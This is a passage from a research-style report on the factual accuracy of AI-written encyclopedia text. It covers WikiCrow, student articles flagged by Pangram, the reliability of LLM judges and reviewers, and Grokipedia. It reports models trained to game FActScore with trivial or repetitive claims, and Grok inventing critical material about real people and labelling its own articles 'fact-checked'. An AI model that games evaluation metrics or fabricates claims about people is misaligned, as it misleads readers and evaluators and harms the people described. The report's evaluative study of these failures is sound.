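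The two-thirds figure is particularly hard to interpret because it counts whole articles. Wiki Education describes a failed article as one that contains a sentence its source doesn't support, but doesn't give a minimum number of such sentences. If one is enough, almost any long article will fail. At WikiCrow's rate of 13.9%, about 95% of articles with 20 cited statements would have at least one failure, assuming that failures are independent. At Wikipedia's 28.8%, more than 99% would. Since the reviewers passed up to a third of the flagged articles, either they must have been more lenient or many of the articles must have been very short.

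Tests of chatbots also make the problem sound far worse when they count unsupported responses rather than unsupported statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models weren't fully supported by their cited sources. But for GPT-4o with web search, only about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

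Wiki Education's observation that nearly every cited sentence failed verification in most of the flagged articles is therefore more informative than the two-thirds figure. It doesn't include an exact failure rate, but "nearly every" is far above the roughly one quarter that researchers have found in ordinary Wikipedia text. Chance or strict reviewing could hardly explain a difference that large.

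Beginners' text makes for a fairer comparison, and some rough figures exist. On Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's developers track their work, a researcher took a sample of edits from December 2025 in which editors had added a new reference, and began checking them by hand. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* gives results for the first 51, all by people with fewer than ten edits:

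- about 30% of the sources fully supported the sentence
- about 25% supported part of it
- about 25% didn't support it
- the remaining 20% were in another language, behind a paywall or broken

Among the sources the researcher could read in English, roughly three in ten gave no adequate support and another three in ten gave only partial support. The gaps in partial support were often minor. For example, one sentence in the sample states that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it joined A&M Records in 1989. The researcher counted four facts in that sentence, and a source can easily confirm three and omit the year.

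These beginners did badly, but their rate of unsupported claims was still much lower than "nearly every cited sentence". Some of them had probably used chatbots, so beginners who write without AI may do better. Another contributor to the discussion found far fewer unsupported claims in a separate sample, and the researcher agreed that this was probably closer to the rate for Wikipedia as a whole.

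A proper control would be easy to design. Wiki Education has articles that students wrote in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its staff could mix some of these with the flagged articles, hide the dates, and count the unsupported sentences in each article.

### What the detector selects

The 178 articles aren't a random sample of AI-assisted writing, because Pangram finds text that reads as if a model wrote it. It may well not flag an article by a student who asks a chatbot for a draft, then reads the sources, corrects the claims and rewrites the prose. The flagged articles probably contain more text that students pasted in and barely changed, so the result applies to that practice and not to every use of AI.

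False alarms seem to be a smaller concern. Researchers ran student edits from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT through Pangram without giving it the dates, and it classified all of them as human. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites an independent evaluation in which Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, even when other software had altered the text to seem human. If the human-written articles had better citations, any false alarms among the 178 would tend to make AI text look better cited than it is.

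Missed cases are harder to rule out. Wiki Education acknowledges in its July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), that it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. It also says its staff treat a flag as a reason to check the citations, not as proof that somebody used AI. This is sensible because an unsupported sentence needs fixing whoever wrote it.

The review also doesn't separate the articles by chatbot. The students could have used any version of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or another product available between late 2022 and mid-2025, with or without web search. Those models are now old, and the review can't show whether students would do better with a current one.

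### Why both results can be right

WikiCrow and the student articles had little in common apart from the use of a language model, so neither represents AI-written text in general. The table compares the main figures. The percentages for gene articles and beginners leave out statements with no citation and sources that the checkers couldn't use.

| Text | What the checkers judged | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
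| Wikipedia biographies | Single claims | 26.5% |
| Wikipedia gene articles | Statements of one or more sentences | 28.8% |
| WikiCrow gene articles | Statements of one or more sentences | 13.9% |
| Beginners' edits to Wikipedia, December 2025 | Whole sentences | About 30%, and as many again only partly supported |
| GPT-4o with web search, answering questions | Single statements | About 30% |
| Flagged student articles | Whole articles | More than two thirds |

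The two figures for established Wikipedia articles are close, partly by luck. Walden and colleagues judged smaller pieces of text and gave credit for partial support, which lowers their figure. But they didn't allow for common knowledge, which raises it. For the claim that Vidya, an English chef, has poor eyesight, their instructions also required evidence that she was English and a chef.

The gap between WikiCrow and the student articles is probably due mainly to the order of the work. WikiCrow found passages first and then wrote only what they contained. In the student articles, the text and sources seem to have been brought together later, judging by the low number of invented references. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, too, ChatGPT's citations supported far more of its sentences when it had the passages before it wrote.

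The subjects also differed. WikiCrow had the full text of papers about well-studied genes, while a student's topic could be anything without a Wikipedia article, and the best source might be a book that no chatbot could access. The chatbot could still describe what the book probably said, and the student could cite the book for that description.

Differences in sampling also contribute to the gap between the results. Skarlinski and colleagues drew statements at random from all of WikiCrow's articles on the 240 genes, while Wiki Education looked only at articles that the detector Pangram had flagged. Pangram might also have flagged WikiCrow's articles if somebody had pasted them into Wikipedia, but a reviewer would have had to open the sources to distinguish them from a chatbot's guesses.

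Citation failures may also take more work to repair in AI text than in human text. A human editor who cites the wrong paper for a true statement has usually read the right one and can often find it again. When a student pastes in a chatbot's paragraph, there may be no right paper to find, and nobody involved has read the cited one. Wiki Education's staff found that cleaning up the flagged articles took far longer than their authors had probably spent on them, and that it would have been quicker to research and write the articles from scratch than to verify the chatbots' text.

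## How reliable the automatic judges and human readers are

Checking an article by hand takes so long that researchers usually use a judge model, a language model that decides whether the evidence supports each claim. Researchers test judge models against the verdicts of human readers, but both make mistakes. If an article contains few false claims, the judge can make more mistakes in checking it than there are false claims to find.

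### Mistakes before the verdict

Some checks go wrong when a sentence is split into claims, before the judge rates them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Both are true whatever year James was born, so a false birth year would be counted as two supported claims.

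Splitting a sentence into claims can also remove context. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) give the example of a sentence that puts France's 2026 population at 64.5 million, excluding its overseas departments. If a program reduces this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", the judge may compare it with a figure for another year. TriQua attaches the year and the exclusion to the main statement as separate parts, so that a wrong year doesn't make the whole claim fail, and counts repeated parts only once. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore using the same underlying model. The improvement is small, and an eight-point error is still large for a single biography.

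Most splits cause little error, though. *VetScore* (2026), a test of long answers about veterinary medicine, found problems in 11 of 120 split passages, and correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006. But a sentence often has more than one reasonable split. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims.

Poor evidence is a bigger problem. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic checkers on claims from deep research reports. SAFE and VeriScore, which rely on short search excerpts, got 56% and 53% of the verdicts right, while a checker that always answered "supported" would have got about 60%. Both checkers often marked a claim unsupported because their search had failed, and VeriScore recognised only 37% of the supported claims. Both probably do better on biographies.

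The researchers' own agent, which reads whole documents over several rounds of searching, reached 83% with GPT-4.1 and 87% with GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim, so checking the roughly 200 facts in a typical LLMpedia article would cost more than $230.

The judge also needs the right evidence for each claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into parts improved the verdicts when each part came with its own evidence, but when all the parts shared evidence, the verdicts stayed about the same or got worse.

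Saeed and Razniewski's program misses some of the best evidence because it excludes pages behind paywalls, and it sometimes has only a search excerpt when a site blocks it. Their 133 vetted domains include the *Financial Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the journal archive JSTOR, which all restrict much of their text to subscribers. A claim can therefore end up "unverifiable" even though the program found the right page. This probably happens most on subjects whose main sources are academic journals.

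### How trivial claims raise a score

If an article has ten claims and the evidence supports five, its factual precision is 50%. Adding ten trivial claims, such as "she was a person", raises this to 75% without correcting any of the unsupported ones.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to exploit this. One version wrote trivial biographies, and another kept repeating the facts most likely to be true. The last column gives the scores after they applied CORE, their filter for trivial and repeated claims.

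| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, scored 82.2% once it had learned to write trivial biographies. CORE lowered that to 0.7%.

The filter first weights each claim by how hard it would be to guess from statements true of almost anyone with a biography, such as "this person is famous". It then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim follows from another. "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11", so the article gets credit for only one.

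An answer can also score high despite a serious error. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model falsify the most important fact in answers to 6,733 questions. In one answer, the model changed Geronimo from a leader of the Apache to a leader of the Sioux. FActScore fell by only about 5% to 7% because the other claims were still correct.

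One proposal is to label each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" and report whether any vital claim is wrong. This suits a question with one answer better than an encyclopedia article. For open-ended requests such as "Tell me about George Washington", a model labelled 11 of the 29 claims in an average answer as vital.

### What the validations tested

In the LLMpedia study, a human annotator reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence and 30 on web evidence. Saeed and Razniewski selected equal numbers of each type of verdict for this review.

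| Verdict | Judge, Wikipedia | Human, Wikipedia | Judge, web | Human, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 33 | 37 | 10 | 13 |
| Refuted | 33 | 24 | 10 | 7 |
| Unverifiable | 33 | 38 | 10 | 10 |

With Wikipedia evidence, the annotator agreed with 87.9% of the judge's "supported" verdicts, 81.8% of its "refuted" ones and 93.9% of its "unverifiable" ones. These figures don't quite fit the totals, since 81.8% of the judge's 33 "refuted" verdicts is 27, but the annotator gave only 24 "refuted" verdicts in all. Either way, "refuted" was the judge's least reliable verdict.

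Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, leaving the overall rates sound. That may be true in a balanced sample, but in the full random sample, 68.4% of the judge's verdicts were "supported" and only 1.2% were "refuted". If 12.1% of the "supported" verdicts are wrong, correcting them would lower the rate by about eight points, and correcting mistakes in the other two groups would add back at most two. GPT-5-mini's true rate would then be about 60% to 62%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 33 verdicts, and the eight-point drop could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 points.

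The false rate is even less certain. If one of the 33 "supported" verdicts should have been "refuted", the same error rate in the full sample would affect about 2% of all claims, which is more than the reported false rate.

The annotator also saw the judge's verdict and the same evidence the judge had used. Seeing the verdict may have encouraged agreement, and reviewing the same evidence can't reveal whether the program missed a better source. With only one annotator, there is no way to tell how often a second would have disagreed.

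In the Wiki Live Challenge, Wang and colleagues compared automatic judgments of writing quality with human ones. For ten pairs of articles, people decided whether the Wikipedia article or the AI-written one was better on each of 39 writing criteria, making 390 decisions. Six judge models matched these decisions between 72.3% and 83.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and cost 13 cents per article, while DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 76.4% for about two cents.

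The 50% agreement expected from a coin toss is too low a baseline, because Wikipedia's articles won about 71% of the comparisons in the main test. If people preferred them about as often in the ten pairs, a judge that always chose Wikipedia would have done almost as well as the weakest model. The validation also doesn't cover the challenge's fact checks, because a different model made those.

### When false claims are rare

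Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims are false. A judge catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 3% of the true ones.

- It flags 18 of the 20 false claims.
- It also flags about 29 of the 980 true claims.
- Only 18 of its 47 flags, or about 38%, are therefore right.

This judge classifies 97% of the claims correctly, but most of the claims it flags are true. An editor who deleted every flagged claim would remove 29 true statements and 18 false ones. The judge's flags would be more reliable in an article with more errors. If 300 of the 1,000 claims were false, it would make 270 correct flags and 21 wrong ones, so 93% of its flags would be right.

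The judge's overall rate is misleading too, since it flags 4.7% of the claims when only 2% are false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a form that fits this example:

> corrected false rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

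The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the judge wrongly flags, and the catch rate is the share of false claims that it flags. With the numbers above:

> (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.0174 / 0.87 = 0.02

The formula recovers the true rate of 2%, but doesn't identify which flags are right.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the judge's false-alarm rate and catch rate from claims that people have checked. If the false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 3%, the corrected false rate would be 0.9%, and if it were 2%, the corrected rate would be 3.1%. With 200 true and 200 false claims checked by people, Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error gives roughly 2% ± 3 points, which doesn't rule out a false rate of zero. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate and almost none from the catch rate, so having people check more true claims would reduce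 it more than having them check more false ones.

Comparing two models is riskier still, because a judge may be better at grading one than the other. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured judges on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 but 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. In one such test, using the same correction for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence.

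This weakens the comparison between LLMpedia and Grokipedia. Their false rates against Wikipedia differed by one percentage point. The judge could produce the whole gap by wrongly refuting one more true claim in every hundred from Grokipedia than from LLMpedia. Saeed and Razniewski can't rule this out because they drew their validation samples only from GPT-5-mini's articles.

### Experts miss errors too

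These corrections treat human verdicts as the truth, but those verdicts are often wrong or debatable. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous claims and labelling errors in the datasets used to test automatic checkers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues re-examined cases where their agent disagreed with SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, and raised their estimate of the agent's accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. The new figure is probably too high, because they looked only at disagreements and couldn't find mistakes that the agent and the dataset shared.

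The researchers also tested specialists with PhD-level training on reports in their own fields. Among the claims in these reports, they hid some with known answers, and they had altered about four fifths of these to make them false. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing. If they accepted all the true claims, they caught only about half of the false ones.

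The specialists did much better when reviewing an AI checker's work. When the checker disagreed with the current verdict, they read its reasons and decided whether to change the verdict. After three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, they judged 90.9% of the hidden claims correctly. Some of the gain may have come from spending more time on the same claims. The checkers occasionally misled them, but in one breakdown of the results, specialists corrected a mistake after seeing a correct AI verdict in 22% of cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in only 3%.

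Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied which errors experts notice. They recruited ten scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center, who wrote questions about their own papers. Mixtral, a small open model, was given passages from the papers and answered the questions. The scientists first criticised the answers freely, then reviewed them again with a checklist of error types.

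Without the checklist, six of the ten readers mentioned hallucination in general, but only one to three mentioned any given kind, such as invented numbers or technical terms. Only one noticed fabricated citation details, after spotting a mistake in their own name. With the checklist, eight reported fabricated citation details according to the paper's table, though its text lists only five.

The checklist probably helped, but the scientists were also reading the answers for a second time, and no group reread them without it. The study also doesn't report how many answers contained each kind of error, so we can't tell what share the scientists missed. They were much better at judging substance. All ten noticed without the checklist that the model had misunderstood something in their papers, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point.

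### The cost of experts, and when to use them

Experts spent more than 400 hours on the 944 claims in the *DeepFact* benchmark, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, a 200-fact article would take about 85 hours to check. Biographies are much easier, and Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each one checked.

Having several experts check every claim would cost even more, and Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues consider it impractical for research reports because few people share a narrow specialty. But without a second opinion, a reviewer's mistakes are hard to detect. If two people judged each of the 40 shared statements in the WikiCrow study, their nine disagreements mean at least nine of the 80 verdicts, or 11%, were wrong. That is close to the share of WikiCrow's statements that the graders found cited but unsupported.

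Many checks don't need a specialist. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, Mixtral cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. Anyone with the cited papers could catch these errors, and a program could look up each citation's authors, journal and DOI.

Errors of meaning are harder to detect. One answer expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" when it stands for "Blade Vortex Interaction", and then gave a consistent explanation of the wrong subject. Another described how a microphone array was tested before use. The language-model developer on the research team noted that the answer lacked detail, while the expert saw that it had left out the main test, which produced most of the lessons for improving the array. A reader who didn't know about that test would have had no reason to look for it.

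## Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia in public use

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, about 12% as many as the English Wikipedia had. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles. By August 2026 the site had more than six million, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026).

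Musk had called Wikipedia biased. The day after the launch, he wrote that Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy", according to *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Grokipedia's six million articles are still fewer than the English Wikipedia has, so the claim about breadth has not come true. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the claim about accuracy would require an error rate of at most a hundredth of Wikipedia's.

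The site's readership is hard to estimate. DiResta and Robertson cite the analytics firm Similarweb's estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Grokipedia's counter records more than 83 million views of its article on Barack Obama alone. At June's rate, the entire site would have had about 60 million visits since it opened. Unless it was once much busier, many of the counted views probably came from programs rather than people.

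### How Grok makes an article

Four days after the launch, Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", using whatever else is publicly available online to fix mistakes and supply context. Outsiders know little more about how Grok chooses its sources or resolves conflicts between them.

Many articles carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok", but Grok also wrote them. Readers may wrongly assume that somebody else compared the article with its sources. A second pass by the same model can catch some slips, but it is less likely to catch an error that comes from the model's training or from an inaccurate web page that it relies on both times.

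### How much of it comes from Wikipedia

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole site, in the three days after it opened. In *What did Elon change?* (2025), they compared the articles with a copy of Wikipedia from the same week. Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, but did this research independently.

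They found that 56% of the articles ended with a notice that the text was an adaptation of Wikipedia's. The 56% is therefore a count of notices, not of copied sentences. To compare the texts themselves, they took these steps:

1. They cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens.
2. A small language model turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents roughly what the passage is about.
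3. They compared each Grokipedia passage with the passages of the matching Wikipedia article, on a scale where 1 means the same direction in the space of embeddings.

The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for those without it. Some articles without the notice were also copies. For example, Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India reproduced Wikipedia's mistake in "Commissioned on 1996" without crediting Wikipedia.

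Researchers in Dublin compared nearly 18,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia pages with their Grokipedia counterparts. Trinity College Dublin reports that many were close matches, while a substantial group differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, by Mohammadi and Yasseri, and reports that about a third of the articles were close matches and two thirds were substantially rewritten. The rewritten articles were longer and had fewer references per word. Those on religion, history, and literature and art also cited news outlets further to the right.

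A third is well below 56%, probably because Grok rewrote the most-edited articles more often than the rest. Triedman and Mantzarlis found a similar pattern on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, where 93.1% of Grokipedia's articles lacked the notice. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, those that an automatic rater placed in Wikipedia's two best classes, Featured Article and Good Article, were also much more likely to lack it, while Grok mostly copied the short, weak articles.

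Similarity scores don't measure accuracy. If Wikipedia gives a birth year as 1931 and Grokipedia changes it to 1934, the score hardly changes, although at least one of the years must be wrong. An exact copy also keeps any errors Wikipedia had when it was copied. A low score can mean that Grok improved the text. For example, Wikipedia's article on the Canadian actress Ellen David listed her films in one very long sentence, while Grokipedia had a readable summary and a table.

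### What Grokipedia cites

Triedman and Mantzarlis judged the sources using a list on which Wikipedia's editors rate 880 websites that they often argue about. Grokipedia articles without the notice were 3.2 times as likely as the matching Wikipedia articles to cite at least one site rated "generally unreliable", and 13 times as likely to cite a blacklisted one (11.7% of articles, compared with 0.9%).

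Those ratios are partly an effect of length. Suppose that one citation in 2,500 goes to a blacklisted site. An article with 50 citations then has about a 2% chance of containing one, and an article with 200 citations has about an 8% chance, even if the writers of both were equally careful. Grokipedia's articles are much longer than Wikipedia's, and at launch they cited about twice as many sources. Shares of all citations are a fairer comparison:

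| Rating by Wikipedia's editors | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

By this measure, Grokipedia cited unreliable sites a little less than twice as often as Wikipedia did. These figures include the articles it copied, so the rate in its rewritten articles is probably higher. Mantzarlis wrote in Indicator, a publication he co-founded, that Grokipedia cited disfavoured sources 2.6 million times, or 6.0% of all its citations, when the sites Wikipedia has "deprecated" are included.

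Wikipedia was almost certain to do well on its own editors' list, so Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with outside ratings, which combine several expert assessments of news sites on a scale from 0 to 1. Sites scoring 0.6 or more accounted for 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's, a smaller gap but in the same direction. Most citations on both sites lead to pages that neither set of ratings covers.

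Grokipedia rarely cited the most notorious sources. Of its roughly 43 million citations, 42 were to the white nationalist forum Stormfront and 34 were to the conspiracy site InfoWars. It also included 1,050 links to conversations with Grok itself. One of them supports a sentence near the start of the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The user in that conversation had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok ended its answer by describing the results as "some solid, some speculative". The article repeated one of the claims without that warning.

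### Two studies that seem to disagree

Mehdizadeh and colleagues studied newer articles, collected in September 2026. They paired 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited pages with their Grokipedia counterparts and used a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types, such as news, academic work and user-generated content. Some of their results appear to be the opposite of the earlier ones.

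| | Triedman and Mantzarlis | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the Grokipedia text | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Articles | Nearly all | 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited |
| Grokipedia's number of citations | About twice Wikipedia's | 24% below Wikipedia's |
| Academic sources | 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites, 2 of Wikipedia's | About 10% of Grokipedia's citations, 27% of Wikipedia's |

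The choice of articles probably explains much of the difference in numbers. Wikipedia's most-edited pages averaged 337 citations, which is hard to exceed, while an ordinary page has far fewer. Grokipedia had also changed, since xAI appears to have rewritten much of it in March 2026.

The disagreement about academic sources comes partly from how the researchers classified them. About 10% of Wikipedia's citations in the newer study link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified the most-cited sources by website, so they counted these links as citations of a general portal. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each link by the book it led to, and most of the books were scholarly. Their method seems better for this purpose, because whether a book is scholarly doesn't depend on which website hosts it.

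News also made up a smaller share of citations in Grokipedia (30.9%) than in Wikipedia (43.5%). The share of user-generated content, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high as in Wikipedia, and that of publications by campaign groups, charities and think tanks was 2.7 times as high. A second model agreed with the automatic sorting of sources on 82% of a test sample, and where the two models disagreed, people mostly disagreed as well. Sorting errors on that scale could cause some news to be counted as opinion, or the reverse, but are unlikely to explain the large difference in academic sources.

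Grokipedia averaged about 22 citations per 1,000 words, compared with Wikipedia's 34, and its rate varied only about a third as much from article to article. Disputed passages on Wikipedia have more citations because the rules require them. Grokipedia's steadier rate may mean that Grok adds citations routinely rather than where readers most need them, though the study did not test this.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues stress that a source's type doesn't determine its quality. A company's own website is a good source for the year it opened a factory, and a journal article can be wrong. Website ratings have the same limit, and they also don't measure whether the cited page contains the claim. Tuquero found an example in Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist. Grok had copied Wikipedia's text and added that her father died in May 2021. The date may be right, but the cited source, a ranking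 of indie rock songs in *Vice*, was published in 2017 and so can't support it.

Tuquero's other examples include an article on "Monday" that matched 96% of Wikipedia's text but dropped all 22 of its references. Grokipedia's article on the military term "culminating point" was a copy except that it cited the wrong chapter of Carl von Clausewitz's book. Both readers and automatic checkers would have found the Wikipedia originals easier to verify. Tuquero looked at selected articles, so the examples show what kinds of fault occur but not how often.

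### What people found in articles on their own subjects

The most direct evidence about Grokipedia's accuracy comes from people who already knew the facts. The *Guardian* asked Richard Evans, a historian of Nazi Germany, to test it. EDMO's *Elon Musk’s latest move* reports that he found the article on Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and war minister, repeated falsehoods that Speer himself had spread and that a prize-winning biography had corrected in 2017. Evans complained that Grokipedia gives chatroom comments the same standing as serious scholarship.

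Speer's excuses are in print in many places, so Grok didn't invent them. A checker who compared the article with its cited pages might well find support for them. Catching this kind of error requires specialist knowledge of which source has superseded the others.

Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, had a similar experience. Her original entry claimed that her Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election, which she explains in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* it had not done. She calls this a hallucination problem, but also traces the claim to a person who had been spreading it. The claim is a hallucination in the broad sense, but a researcher who reserves the word for invented claims would attribute it to poor choice of sources.

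Charlie Savage, a reporter at the *New York Times*, found fabricated material in Grokipedia's entry about him. Savage (2026) reports in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* that the entry got the basic facts of his career right, and that these seemed to come from Wikipedia and his own web pages. But it also described articles that don't exist and episodes that never happened. All of the fabricated material criticized him from a conservative point of view. Savage thinks that Grok's instructions require such criticism, and that the model made some up because it couldn't find enough.

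The instructions aren't public, so this is an inference, though a plausible one. A required controversies section would push a model to fill gaps in the sources, as any other conventional section would, but with worse consequences for the person concerned. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed in individual entries that Grok's edits seemed to give more prominence to a subject's bias or controversies, but they did not test this across the site.

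In *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse*, the blogger stratofanatic (2025) checked the sections on the modern revival of this kind of poetry, a hobby the blogger has written about extensively. The blogger found many true statements and no outright hallucinations, and judged the entry surprisingly accurate but also "dangerously almost accurate". Grok had often cited the blogger's own work, so it had a good specialist source to draw on.

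### Thirty-two errors in one biography

Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, checked Grokipedia's two articles about him for mistakes in November 2026. In one, Grok had merged him with a baseball player and coach of the same name who died in 2002, describing a man who managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 and later won a Pulitzer Prize. Adair found more errors in that article than he could count. The other article is about the right man, and *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports 32 errors in it. Both articles were labeled "fact-checked by Grok".

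Adair classified only seven of the 32 mistakes as hallucinations, by which he meant details that Grok seemed to have made up. For example, the article listed an award from Manhattan College that he never received, and said PolitiFact began by checking claims in a Tampa mayoral race. He put the other 25 mistakes in different categories. A count of hallucinations in the article could therefore be seven or 32, depending on whether it includes only inventions or every false statement.

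The article has 32 errors in 5,600 words. If its facts are as dense as those in the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues checked, it contains about 1,260 facts, and 2.5% are false. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because the article repeats itself (it explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times). The 2.5% estimate is close to the 1.8% false rate that Saeed and Razniewski measured for Grokipedia against Wikipedia. An article can therefore be "littered with mistakes", as Adair puts it, and still score about 97% on a claim-by-claim test.

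Length alone doesn't explain Grokipedia's errors. Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him. At Grokipedia's rate of errors per word, that article would have had about four. If errors occurred independently, the chance of finding none would be about 2%.

All of these people chose articles they had a reason to read, often ones about themselves, and people who find a false claim about themselves are more likely to publish than people who don't. To estimate the site's error rate, researchers would need to pick articles at random and have specialists compare them blind with the Wikipedia versions, much as *Nature*'s reviewers did with Wikipedia and Britannica. Medicine would be a good subject for this test because errors could harm readers and many people are qualified to review the articles.

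### An error that wasn't one

The first version of PolitiFact's check mistakenly listed Grokipedia's statement that "physics is traditionally the first award presented in the Nobel Prize ceremony" as misleading. PolitiFact objected that the prize for medicine had come first in recent years.

Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to verify online information, wanted to use the example in a lesson. He ran the claim through a long prompt he had written for a commercial language model, which searched for evidence on both sides. The output indicated that Grokipedia was right. The Nobel committees announce the medicine prize first, in October, but the physics prize comes first at the December ceremony. Caulfield then confirmed the order from the printed programme and a video of the ceremony, as he describes in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*. PolitiFact checked with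 the Nobel Foundation and removed the example on 5 December 2025.

Caulfield blames the mistake partly on the word "hallucination". People who call an error a hallucination tend to stop investigating, because random invention needs no further explanation. If the fact-checker had looked for the source of Grok's claim, they would have found it in minutes. Caulfield prefers to use the word only after ruling out other causes, such as merging two things or relying on a bad page. In his experience, most errors by models that can search have such causes.

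Adair's count fits that view, since 25 of the 32 errors were not pure invention. Caulfield's approach also has a practical advantage, because errors with different causes need different remedies. A better list of sources might have prevented the falsehoods about Speer, but it would not have prevented the confusion between two men named Bill Adair.

Grokipedia should have cited a source for the Nobel sentence. A link to the programme of the ceremony would have settled the matter.

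### What Grokipedia does well

Adair would give Grok a D if it were a writing student, but he also thinks Wikipedia's editors should learn from it. He finds Grok good at digging up details from obscure parts of the internet and at supplying content and context that Wikipedia often lacks. The Wikipedia article about him is correct, so it would get a perfect score for factual precision, but it dwells on trivial events, passes over larger ones, and contains no criticism of his work.

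His argument about balance is harder to assess. A biography without any criticism can be one-sided, and a system that searches widely might find criticism that volunteers missed or left out. In Savage's entry, however, the criticism was the part that Grok made up. An instruction to include criticism could improve articles about people who have real critics, but it could also lead the system to invent criticism of people who have few, unless it can leave the section out.

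DiResta and Robertson criticise how xAI runs Grokipedia but say that it has many thorough and well-organised articles. They think an AI-assisted encyclopedia could cover important events and people more broadly than Wikipedia, particularly if people stayed involved. The blogger on alliterative verse thought that ordinary readers might find Grokipedia helpful if Wikipedia disappeared.

Despite its flaws, Grokipedia may also have indirectly improved Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. After Grokipedia opened, the biographies with a Grokipedia counterpart gained more readers and more human edits than the others. The increase in editing was larger where the two versions differed more. One explanation is that editors compare the versions and fix the problems they find in Wikipedia.

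### How readers get a mistake corrected

Readers can't edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest changes. According to *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, a reader highlights a passage and fills in a form with a summary of the change and, optionally, new wording and sources. Grok then approves or rejects the suggestion. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found that in the early months half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes.

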